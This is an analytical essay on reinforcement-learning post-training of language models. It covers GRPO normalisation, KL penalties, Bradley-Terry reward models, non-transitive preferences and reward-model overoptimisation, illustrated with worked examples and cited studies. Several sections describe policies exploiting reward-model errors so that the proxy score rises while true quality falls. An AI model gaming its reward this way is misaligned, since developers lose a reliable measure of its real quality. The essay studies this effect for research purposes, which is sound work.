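Suppose eight answers to a question earn 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If two are correct, subtracting the mean gives a correct answer a score of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. If six are correct, the scores are 0.25 and −0.75. A correct answer's score falls as the policy improves, but the gap between correct and wrong is always 1. The replicator equation also subtracts the mean, even when every fitness is constant. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean gives the same average update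 as comparing each answer with the rest of its group, apart from a constant factor that can be offset by adjusting the learning rate. The expected update still follows the gradient of expected reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap depend on the policy. The gap is 2 when half of the eight answers are correct and about 3 when only one is. For right-or-wrong rewards on a single question, this affects only how fast the probability $p$ of a correct answer rises. The table gives that rate, assuming large groups and a perfect checker.

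| Method | Rate | At $p$ = 50% | At $p$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.048 |
| Ordinary gradient | $[p(1-p)]^2$ | 0.063 | 0.0023 |
| GRPO | $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$ | 0.125 | 0.010 |

On a question that the policy gets right 5% of the time, progress is 28 times slower than at 50% under the ordinary gradient, but only 12 times slower under GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which offsets part of the slowdown that the softmax causes.

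Davis and Recht (2025) prove in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO climbs a fixed, increasing function of $p$ for any group size. For large groups, this is the arcsine function given earlier. Over many questions, GRPO climbs the average of this function, which differs from average accuracy because it gives more weight to very hard and very easy questions. On a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the weight on these problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. Davis and Recht note that a policy that could answer everything correctly would be the best under either objective. The weights matter when improving on some questions makes the policy worse on others.

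### When the division changes which response wins

With other kinds of reward, the division can change more than the speed. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that GRPO's standardised update does not usually follow the gradient of expected reward. For example, Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of an uncertain event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. Over many events, this reward is highest for honest probabilities.

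Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the policy answers "70%" half the time and "90%" the other half. "90%" scores 0.25 more than "70%" when the event happens and 1.10 less when it doesn't, so "70%" is better by 0.15 on average. But all the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome, so dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the two differences the same size. In a group with equal numbers of each answer, "90%" then gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. That averages +0.4, so the normalized reward favors the overconfident answer.

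Bereket and Leskovec found this in practice. On simulated data, GRPO pushed predictions to the highest or lowest probability available. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.24 with the division and 0.002 without it. For a language model trained to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the gaps were 0.29 and 0.04. Since nothing else differed, this is strong evidence that the division caused the overconfidence.

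They also calculated that the bias towards overconfident answers grows as the policy becomes more overconfident, so the effective reward of an answer depends on the policy's other answers. This is frequency dependence without any retraining. However, their simulated runs settled at extreme predictions instead of cycling. The runs show that the division can replace the intended objective, but not that it leaves training without a fixed objective.

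Circling is possible in principle. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) observes that in groups of two, GRPO gives +1 to the response with the higher reward and −1 to the other, however large the difference. A response's effective reward therefore depends only on how often it outscores the policy's own responses.

Imagine a noisy grader that picks at random from three marks for each response. It gives response A 2, 4 or 9, B 1, 6 or 8, and C 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, so training on expected reward would leave the policy where it is. But A outscores B in five of the nine possible pairings, B outscores C in five of nine, and C outscores A in five of nine. With groups of two, GRPO turns three equal rewards into rock-paper-scissors. The noise is essential, since a frozen reward model gives a response the same score every time and its rankings can't form a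 cycle. (Human preferences can be cyclic without any help from GRPO.)

Vojnovic and Yun show that the size of the reward differences matters again in very large groups. The reward for every response to a prompt is divided by the same number, the standard deviation under the previous policy, so the responses' relative advantages don't change.

### The KL penalty as frequency dependence

Some rewards depend directly on how common a response is. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses training that rewards an answer for matching the policy's other answers to the same question. If three answers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, their expected rewards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, regardless of which is correct. Because matching is mutual, the payoffs are symmetric, and training increases a fixed function, the probability that two answers match. In this example, that probability starts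 at 0.38 and approaches 1 as the most common answer's share approaches 100%.

The KL penalty works in the opposite direction. Once it is included, a response's effective reward is

$$g(y) = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose two responses both have a reward of zero, the reference gives each a probability of 50%, and $\beta$ is 1. If the policy is at 80/20, the common response has an effective reward of $-\log(0.8/0.5) = -0.47$ and the rare one has $-\log(0.2/0.5) = +0.92$. If the policy is at 20/80, the two values swap. Each response's effective reward therefore depends on the policy, even though the reward model is frozen.

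The penalised objective from the first section is nevertheless one fixed function of the policy. In this example it is −0.19 at 80/20, −0.02 at 60/40 and 0 at 50/50, where training comes to rest. The reason is that each effective reward is the slope of that function in the direction of its response, apart from a constant shared by all responses. Under the replicator equation, the function rises at a rate equal to the variance in effective reward:

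$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

Fisher's result therefore holds in full here. In the prisoner's dilemma, mean fitness fell because the fitness of the individual types was falling on average. Here that average change is exactly zero, because the fitness losses of responses that are becoming more common cancel the gains of those becoming rarer.

Vojnovic and Yun find that GRPO's penalty, as usually written, in effect measures the KL divergence in the other direction, from the reference to the policy. This changes the effective rewards at 80/20 to −0.38 and +1.5. It also changes which function rises, but that function is still fixed.

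Developers can also subtract the penalty from each response's reward before GRPO normalises the group. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that this distorts the objective. In the example with equal rewards, the penalty is then the only source of variation, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\beta$. In a large group, the common response gets an advantage of −0.5 and the rare one +2, whether $\beta$ is 1 or 0.001.

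Frequency dependence therefore removes the fixed score for each response, but not always the fixed objective for the policy as a whole. The KL penalty leaves such an objective in place because the penalty on each response depends only on that response's own probability. With a retrained reward model, raising the probability of one response changes the comparisons that determine the scores of others. If any two responses affect each other's scores equally, as with symmetric payoffs, some fixed function of the policy still rises. The policy may cycle if the effects are one-sided, as when more paper lowers rock's score but more rock raises paper's.

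## If preferences fit a single score, does retraining change the goal or only the estimate?

If judges' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the target reward does not depend on what the policy currently writes, and retraining changes only the estimate of that reward. This also requires that the reward model can represent the true scores and that every response appears in the comparisons.

### Why the target stays the same

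Suppose judges prefer one response to another with probability $p$, and the reward model predicts $q$. The average loss on that pair is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term, $H(p)$, is the loss that even a perfect model would incur, because judges' choices are noisy. The second is the extra cost of predicting $q$ instead of $p$, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Over all pairs of responses to a prompt, the loss is

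$$\mathcal{L}(r)=\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\Big[H(p_{ij})+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)\Big]$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that are between responses $i$ and $j$. The policy affects this loss only through these shares. If Bradley-Terry holds, the true scores bring every KL term to zero at once, so changing the shares cannot make any other scores fit better.

The solution is also unique, apart from a constant for each prompt, if the comparisons link all the responses. Every pair in the data must have exactly the right score gap, and together those gaps determine every score relative to the others.

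For example, suppose a prompt has a poor, a fair and a good response with strengths 1, 2 and 4. A response's strength is $e$ raised to its score, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. So the good response beats the fair one 2/3 of the time and the poor one 4/5 of the time, and the fair one beats the poor one 2/3 of the time. The table compares a policy that gives all three equally often with one that gives the good response 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. A response's win rate is its chance of beating a response sampled from the policy, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

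| Response | Fitted score | Win rate, equal shares | Win rate, 10/10/80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Fair | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Good | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The good response's win rate drops from 0.66 to 0.55 because it is now mostly compared with itself, but its score doesn't change. In a batch of 1,700 comparisons between different responses, the number between good and fair rises from 567 to 800, but the good response wins two thirds of them either way. Odds of two to one always give a score gap of $\log 2$, or 0.69.

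A win rate against the current policy is therefore frequency-dependent even when the underlying score is not. It is also a poor measure of progress, because the policy's average win rate against itself is 0.5 under both mixes, although its average score has risen from 0.69 to 1.18. The other two responses share most of the drop in the good response's win rate, so the drop would have little effect on training even if developers used win rates as the reward. The gap between good and fair would widen only from 0.156 to 0.163.

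### When the reward model is too simple

Retraining can change the goal even if the judges' preferences fit a single score for each response, because the reward model may be unable to represent those scores. Suppose we have unlimited data on three responses that are one, two and three paragraphs long and have true scores of 0, 2 and 1, but the reward model can only award a fixed number of points per paragraph. If nearly all the comparisons are between one and two paragraphs, the best fit is close to 2 points per paragraph. If the policy then learns to write longer answers and nearly all the comparisons are between two and three paragraphs, the best fit is close to −1, so the retrained model penalizes length even though the judges' scores haven't changed.

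Real reward models are far more flexible than this, but they are often much too small to match the judgments of whoever eventually judges the policy. Ackermann and colleagues' argument that the target moves with the policy depends on a limitation like this. If their reward model could represent the true human reward, the best model for the first policy would also be the best for later ones.

The remaining condition, that every response appears in the data, would eventually be met with unlimited sampling, because a language model gives every possible response a probability above zero. But real datasets are finite, and a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in one.

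### Why developers still need fresh comparisons

With finite data, the accuracy of a response's score depends on how often the response appears. The true gap between the good and fair responses is 0.69. An estimate of that gap from 500 direct comparisons alone has a standard error of about 0.1. With 20 comparisons, the standard error is nearly 0.5. For responses that never appear, the reward model has to extrapolate from ones that do.

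This would do little harm if the policy kept producing the same responses. But training moves the policy towards high scores, and some scores are high only because they are wrong. Suppose a prompt has a vast number of equally good responses, and the reward model's errors on them follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Under the KL-penalised objective with weight $\beta$, the best policy's average score is inflated by

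$$\frac{s^2}{\beta}=s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the policy's divergence from the reference. With $s=0.5$, the inflation is 0.25 when $\beta$ is 1 and 2.5 when $\beta$ is 0.1. None of this is real improvement, since all the responses are equally good.

A reward model can make larger errors on responses that are rare in its training data. Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that the error in the policy's average reward is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data times a coverage coefficient. The coefficient is 1 if the policy matches the training data and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that are rare there.

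Suppose the poor, fair and good responses make up 60%, 39% and 1% of the training data, and rewards run from 0 to 1. The reward model is exact on the first two but scores the good response 0.5 too high. Its root-mean-square error on the training data is only 0.05. If the policy moves to shares of 10%, 10% and 80%, the coverage coefficient is 8, so the bound is 0.4. The actual error is also 0.4, because the reward model now scores 80% of the policy's responses 0.5 too high. New comparisons from this policy would contain the good response much more often and would quickly correct its score.

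The Pong agents trained only on early comparisons failed for the same reason.

### How overoptimisation grows

The bell-curve example has the reward model's score rising while true quality stays flat. In practice, quality usually rises first and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which first appeared in 2022. They trained small reward models on a gold model's labels, then optimised policies against the small models while tracking the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

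$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The first part grows in proportion to $d$, as the inflation does in the bell-curve example. The second part eventually outweighs it. Whatever the constants, the formula has the gold score returning to its starting level at a KL about 7.4 times that of its peak. (This follows from setting the formula and its slope to zero.)

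Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It followed a different formula, but for both methods the constants changed smoothly as the reward model grew. They also found that larger policies gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount, and that their gold scores peaked at about the same KL.

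In this setup, the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved. At a given KL divergence, it let policies reach a higher score from the trained reward model but didn't measurably improve the gold score. Developers who want to move the policy further without losing quality need a better reward model.

Later studies have extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula's typical prediction error was half that of a quadratic curve. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added the amount of preference data to the law. Their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4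 billion parameters.

In all these experiments with a gold model, the standard of quality stays fixed while the policy overoptimises. An error in a single frozen reward model is enough to make the policy's true quality rise and then fall, so that pattern is not evidence that the goal has moved.

### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the reward model with the labels they already have. They give each old comparison an importance weight, which is the ratio of the pair's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it:

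$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

$\pi_1$ is the original policy and $\pi_i$ is the current one. If the policy moves from equal shares of poor, fair and good responses to 10%, 10% and 80%, each old comparison between a good and a fair response gets a weight of 0.72, and each one between a poor and a fair response gets 0.09. Ackermann and colleagues prove that with enough labels, a reward model trained with these weights fits the current policy's responses as well as any model of its type could. Their bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so the method needs more data as the policy moves further from the original.

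If Bradley-Terry holds and the reward model can represent the true scores, the weighted and unweighted fits approach the same scores in the limit, and the weights mainly add noise. Reweighting helps in the limit only if it changes the scores the fit approaches. A toy experiment illustrates this with a reward surface that has many bumps and a reward model with only four hidden units. The model cannot fit the whole surface, but reweighting lets it fit the part the policy has reached. Ordinary training stalled, while training with three successive reward models came close to the best possible policy.

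The method also worked on language models. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts, with an eight-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. Ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and the new method with three reward models beat them 73.6% of the time, averaged over three runs. The new method used no additional labels, so one might conclude that the target had changed and that reweighting had adjusted for the change.

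The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the weights were almost equal. To reduce noise, the researchers capped each ratio at about 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. The highest possible weight was then 1.0023, and a comparison that had become a million times less likely still had a weight of 0.986.

Each time the researchers retrained the reward model, they also made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with the new reference but the original reward model won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% with two reward models and 71.7% with three. Moving the reference accounts for most of the gain. Some of the rest may come from retraining itself, since a new reward model can make different mistakes from those the policy has learned to exploit. A run that retrained with equal weights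 would separate this effect from the effect of the weights.

The labels in this experiment also did not follow Bradley-Terry. The response with the higher gold score always won, however small the difference, whereas under Bradley-Terry any finite gap in scores gives a win rate below 100%.

In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) also adapted reward models without new labels. They noticed that after PPO, the reward model gave nearly equal scores to different responses from the new policy. The responses may have become more alike in quality, in which case nearly equal scores would be correct. Their method first adjusts the reward model to widen the differences between its scores for current responses, then uses the adjusted model to determine how to update the original on the old labels.

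Over successive rounds, their policy's win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 39% to 73% on helpfulness and then fell to 67%. It peaked in the third round on harmlessness and in the fourth on summarisation, then fell on both. Each figure comes from about 100 prompts, so a drop of five or six points could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in all three tasks. One would expect this pattern if the old labels contained limited information about the new responses.

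### What theory guarantees

Several theorems show that online RLHF can find the best policy if the conditions for a fixed target hold. They usually bound the regret, which is how far the policies used fall short of the best possible policy, summed over all rounds and measured by true reward minus the KL penalty.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe one such result in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, for an algorithm that retrains the reward model after every new comparison, using all the comparisons collected so far. The fit includes a bonus for reward models under which some policy could do very well, which encourages the policy to try responses whose quality is still uncertain. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the regret, or total shortfall, after $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly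 as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so 100 times as many rounds make it about ten times smaller.

The bound also contains the factor $e^{2r_{\max}+r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ limits the size of the reward. If $r_{\max}$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, this factor is about 163,000. The theorem establishes that the process converges on the right policy, but with a factor this large it gives almost no indication of how many labels a developer would need. A refinement by Li and Yan avoids the exponential factor in a simpler setting, but its regret grows somewhat faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

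Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the bonus is unnecessary. Their algorithm fits a reward model to the data and uses the best policy for that model, without allowing for uncertainty. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore at most doubles the part of the bound that depends on $T$, compared with a 32-fold increase under the $\sqrt{T}$ bound.

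This works because the KL penalty already keeps the policy exploring. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward model gives each response at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. When $\beta$ is 0.1, no response becomes more than about 22,000 times rarer than in the reference policy. The algorithm also takes one response in every pair from the reference policy, so the data always includes that policy's responses. But here, too, the bound includes an exponential factor, $e^{1/\beta}$.

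Both results assume that the set of candidate reward models contains the true reward. They also assume that the true reward is fixed from the start, which gives them a single best policy to measure regret against. They are therefore good evidence that retraining can find a fixed goal, but not that a real system has one. They also don't guarantee steady progress, since a bound on total regret allows some rounds to be worse than the ones before.

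### Four rounds with a fixed judge

Wolf and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on overoptimisation across repeated rounds. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters to follow instructions, using reward models with 70 million parameters or, in some runs, 160 million. In each of four rounds, the policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model from the same starting point. They then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps, checking it every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen prompts. They ran most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds and one with four.

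The experiments used a very weak KL penalty ($\beta$ = 0.0001), which let the policy move far from its starting point. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL passed about 200, although the policy was still training to raise the reward model's score. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at high KL.

In their main experiment, Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from the original model in every round and trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, and the policy reached higher gold scores at the same KL. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The researchers also compared the full distributions of both scores. These diverged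 again at high KL in every round, fastest in the first, so similar averages could hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses.

#### Why pooling the data helped

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, especially at KL values between 50 and 200. Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons did worse, as did using a total of 1,000 sampled from every round. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times as large as the others, so its advantage may come only from having more data.

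Contrasting the two smaller datasets is more informative about the target, because they differ in their mix of responses but not in size. If the target had moved a lot between rounds, the latest comparisons should have been the most useful, but sampling from every round did slightly better. This is only weak evidence of a stable target, because the policy restarted from the original model each time. It passed through the kinds of responses seen in earlier rounds before it reached new ones, so the old comparisons remained relevant.

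The researchers also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, averaging their parameters or using the lowest score. With the smaller reward models, averaging did not clearly beat using the latest model alone. With the larger ones, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or using the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

#### Why some policies did not recover

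Retraining the reward model did not always fix a policy that had already overoptimised. In one version, each round started from the previous round's final policy instead of the original model. This policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Another version also trained its reward models on the sampled data but restarted the policy from the original model each round. It improved every round, so the starting policy seems to have caused the failure. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after so much training. A policy that gives nearly the same response every time produces few better alternatives to learn from, even if the new reward model would score them higher.

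They also tried starting each round from a mixture of the previous round's starting and final parameters. Performance improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover, and the method remained worse than restarting from the original model. It did considerably better with the larger reward models.

These failures show that training can fail to reach a goal even when the goal is fixed. The gold model ranked responses the same way in every round, but the outcome still depended on how the policy had behaved earlier. Someone who saw only the policy's behaviour might think its goal had changed permanently.

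The gold model's scores never change, so the experiment can show an estimate moving closer to a fixed standard, but not whether the goal would change under other judges. The target could still move if a 70-million-parameter model is too small to reproduce those scores, but with only 1,000 new comparisons a round, the experiment cannot distinguish this from sampling error.

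## If preferences do not fit a single score, does the reward follow the policy?

If no set of scores reproduces the judges' preferences, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses appear in the comparisons. In online RLHF, the policy produces those responses. Munos and colleagues prove that a response's score can therefore change because the policy has changed, even with the same judges and unlimited data. Whether training still raises some fixed function of the policy depends on the pattern of preferences and on details of the method, such as the KL penalty.

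### Why the best-fitting reward depends on the policy

Suppose that both responses in every comparison come from the same policy $\pi$, that data is unlimited, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Let $P(y\succ z)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers $y$ to $z$. At the best fit, a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

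$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_z \pi(z)\,P(y\succ z)$$

The left-hand side is the reward model's predicted win rate for $y$ against the policy, and the right-hand side is the actual win rate. The best-fitting reward model therefore predicts every response's overall win rate correctly, but it can still be wrong about particular pairs, as long as the errors cancel.

Suppose the scores fitted to the first policy predict that $y$ beats $z$ with probability $q$, but the true probability is $p \neq q$. Let a second policy copy the first policy half the time and give $z$ the other half. Under the old scores, the predicted win rate of $y$ against the second policy is half its predicted win rate against the first, plus $q/2$. Its actual win rate is half its actual win rate against the first, plus $p/2$. The predicted and actual win rates against the first policy were equal, so those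 against the second differ, and the old scores cannot be the best fit for the second policy.

Whenever the fit is imperfect, at least one gap between scores would be different under some other policy. The theorem does not give the size of the difference or guarantee that training will move the policy in a direction that produces it.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to prove that an unrestricted reward model ranks responses by their win rate against the policy that produced the data. The left-hand side is the predicted win rate, which rises with $r(y)$, and the equation sets it equal to the actual win rate. A response with a higher score therefore has a higher actual win rate.

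This ranking is a version of the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and note that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2024. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, in RLHF the model changes while developers collect the data. The model trained in one round therefore changes how often each response appears in the next round's comparisons.

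The ranking by win rate holds only if both responses in each pair come from the same distribution. If developers choose pairs in some other way, such as picking clips on which several reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did, different responses are compared against different sets of alternatives. Their win rates are then not directly comparable.

### Four groups of judges

Suppose a prompt has three responses and the judges fall into four groups.

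| Share of judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | B | C |
| 5% | A | C | B |
| 5% | C | A | B |
| 40% | B | C | A |

Overall, 60% of judges prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer A to C. The Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce these rates. Under that model, odds of 3 to 2 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C imply odds of 27 to 2 for A over C, which is 93% rather than 55%.

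The best fit therefore depends on how often each response appears. The next table compares a policy that produces A, B and C equally often with one that produces A and B 45% of the time each and C 10%. Identical responses again count as half a win, and C's score is set to zero by convention.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, equal shares | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Fitted score, equal shares | 0.86 | 1.08 | 0 |
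| Win rate, 45/45/10 | 0.55 | 0.495 | 0.30 |
| Fitted score, 45/45/10 | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0 |

A and B swap ranks and, to two decimal places, scores. B beats C 90% of the time, so it benefits when C is common. A loses to C almost half the time but beats B in direct comparisons. If C makes up a share $c$ of the samples, A's win rate exceeds B's by $0.1-0.45c$, so A ranks above B only when $c$ is below 2/9, or about 22%.

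This is frequency dependence in the strict sense. In biological terms, B's fitness advantage over A depends on how common C is, even though none of the judges has changed their mind. Unlike the frequency dependence that some training algorithms add, it changes the reward itself.

The policy's own training can trigger the flip. If the policy starts with equal shares and is trained against the first set of scores with a KL penalty of weight 1, the shares become 38% for A, 47% for B and 16% for C. Those scores favour B, but training on them also pushes C's share below 22%, so the retrained reward model puts A ahead of B. A frozen reward model would have kept B ahead.

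Even so, training in this example can have a fixed policy objective, namely A's share. A beats each of the others head to head, so its win rate against any mixture that includes them is above a half. If the reward is the win rate and the policy follows the replicator equation, A's share, which is a fixed function of the policy, rises throughout training, even though B's share may rise and then fall.

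*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler case with five voters and three colours. Two voters rank red first, green second and blue third. Three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, although a majority put blue first. Without green on the list, blue beats red by three votes to two. If a policy samples the colours, the same calculation as above puts red ahead only when green makes up more than 20% of the samples. Green's share can therefore determine whether the reward model scores red or blue higher, even though no voter ranks green first.

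When responses are text, an answer's share includes all its paraphrases. A policy may word one answer in hundreds of ways and another in only a few, and each version counts as a separate opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Procaccia and colleagues that, under standard Bradley-Terry training, adding a near-copy of one response can noticeably change the scores of unrelated ones.

### When the order stays the same

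The difference between two responses' win rates is a weighted average, over all opponents, of how much better one does than the other:

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big[P(y\succ z)-P(y'\succ z)\big]$$

If $y$ does at least as well as $y'$ against every opponent, no change in the policy can reverse their order. The order of A and B could flip above only because B does better than A against C but worse against the other two.

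Disagreement among judges doesn't always allow the policy to change the order of the scores. Suppose half the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores of 0, 2 and 4 for a poor, a fair and a good response, while the other half choose at random. Judges then prefer fair to poor 69% of the time and good to fair 69% of the time. From those two rates, Bradley-Terry would predict that they prefer good to poor 83% of the time, but the actual rate is 74%. Because no single set of scores fits all three rates, the gaps between the fitted scores depend on the policy. The order never changes, though, because the good response does better than the fair one against every opponent, and the fair one does better than the poor one.

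A change in the gaps can still affect training, but in this case every version of the reward scores the same response highest. A reversal matters much more than a rescaling to whether the objective is fixed.

Some developers collect several labels per pair and record only the majority's choice, discarding the rates. Halpern and colleagues say this practice is common in prominent systems. In the four-group example, A would then win every comparison with B and C, and would lead under any mix of samples. This helps only if the majority's choices form a consistent order. If a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the labels still contain a cycle, and the ranking still depends on the policy.

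### When the reward model cannot represent the scores

A reward model that is too small can also make the best fit depend on the policy, as in the earlier paragraph-counting example. Such a model can make errors even when every pair appears equally often.

Suppose the reward model again awards a fixed number of points per paragraph, and all judges prefer answers with two paragraphs to those with three, and either to those with one. The best fit is then about 0.75 points per paragraph, which ranks three-paragraph answers first. The model gets the order of two and three paragraphs wrong because it can only get the other two pairs right by awarding a positive number of points per paragraph.

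Halpern and colleagues report a general result of this kind by Ge and colleagues. A trained reward model that is a weighted sum of known features can rank one response above another that every judge prefers. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer types of reward model. These proofs establish that such cases exist, but do not establish how often large neural networks make the same mistake. They also show that the ranking by win rate is a property of an idealised, unrestricted reward model. Such a model always gives the higher score to a response that every judge prefers to another, provided each judge's preferences are consistent.

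### How well do real preferences fit?

Judges often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs of responses, each judged by three to five people. In 24% of the pairs, judges disagreed about which response was better, even after the researchers left out pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. The Bradley-Terry model allows for such disagreement. If a pair splits judges 60 to 40, the model gives the two responses scores that are 0.4 points apart. To test the model, researchers have to check whether the splits for different pairs are consistent with one another.

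*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) made such a check on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, it analyzed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Scores for 32 models have only 31 independent differences, which leaves 43 independent ways for the 74 win rates to be inconsistent with any scores. Even votes that follow Bradley-Terry exactly would show some inconsistency by chance, so the researchers simulated 2,000 such datasets. The real votes were more cyclic than most of the simulated ones. The probability of a result at least this extreme by chance was 4.6% with a minimum of 50 votes per pair and 0.8% with a minimum of 200.

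This is moderate evidence that human votes do not fit a single score per model, but weaker evidence that they do not fit a single score per response. The votes cover many prompts, and one model may be better at code and another at poetry, so cycles between models can appear even if every prompt has a consistent ranking of responses. A reward model takes the prompt as an input, so it can avoid pooling across prompts. But it usually pools the preferences of different judges, which can also create cycles.

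Munos and colleagues give an example with three judges, each with a consistent ranking, where two thirds of the judges prefer the first response to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. If three judges rank three responses at random, the probability of such a cycle is 12 in 216, or about 6%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with at least three judges and random rankings, the probability that some cycle exists approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. A language model can give so many responses that a cycle would be almost certain if rankings were random, but real judges do not rank at random. They mostly agree that a correct answer is better than gibberish, and this agreement makes cycles rarer, especially between responses of clearly different quality.

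Many developers now use language models as judges, and these judges can be inconsistent as well. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared answers from groups of three models, some close in quality and others far apart, and found non-transitive judgments across the groups. *ELSPR* (2025) says the problem is significant even for GPT-4 and that earlier attempts to fix it with six prompt templates brought limited improvement. The number of such cases depends on the definition used; *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) counts a case as intransitive when the judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C, which includes ties between A and C as well as true cycles.

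More recent evidence suggests that more capable models have more consistent preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured choices by 20 models and found that the probability of a cycle fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 on questions from Quora. Part of this correlation comes from position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of where it appears. Among the 14 models without a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. The models were expressing their own preferences, not grading responses for training, so the result may not fully apply to AI judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes a different explanation for the remaining cycles, that a model alternates between several orderings, each of which is consistent. If so, a single AI judge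 resembles a mixed group of human judges, and retraining on its labels can have the same effect as retraining on theirs.

A reward can follow the policy even when cycles are rare. The four-group example contains no cycles, since majorities consistently rank A over B over C, yet the reward model's ranking flips. The figures above make some misfit likely, but none of them measures how far a retrained reward would move as a policy changes.

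### Rewarding the win rate directly

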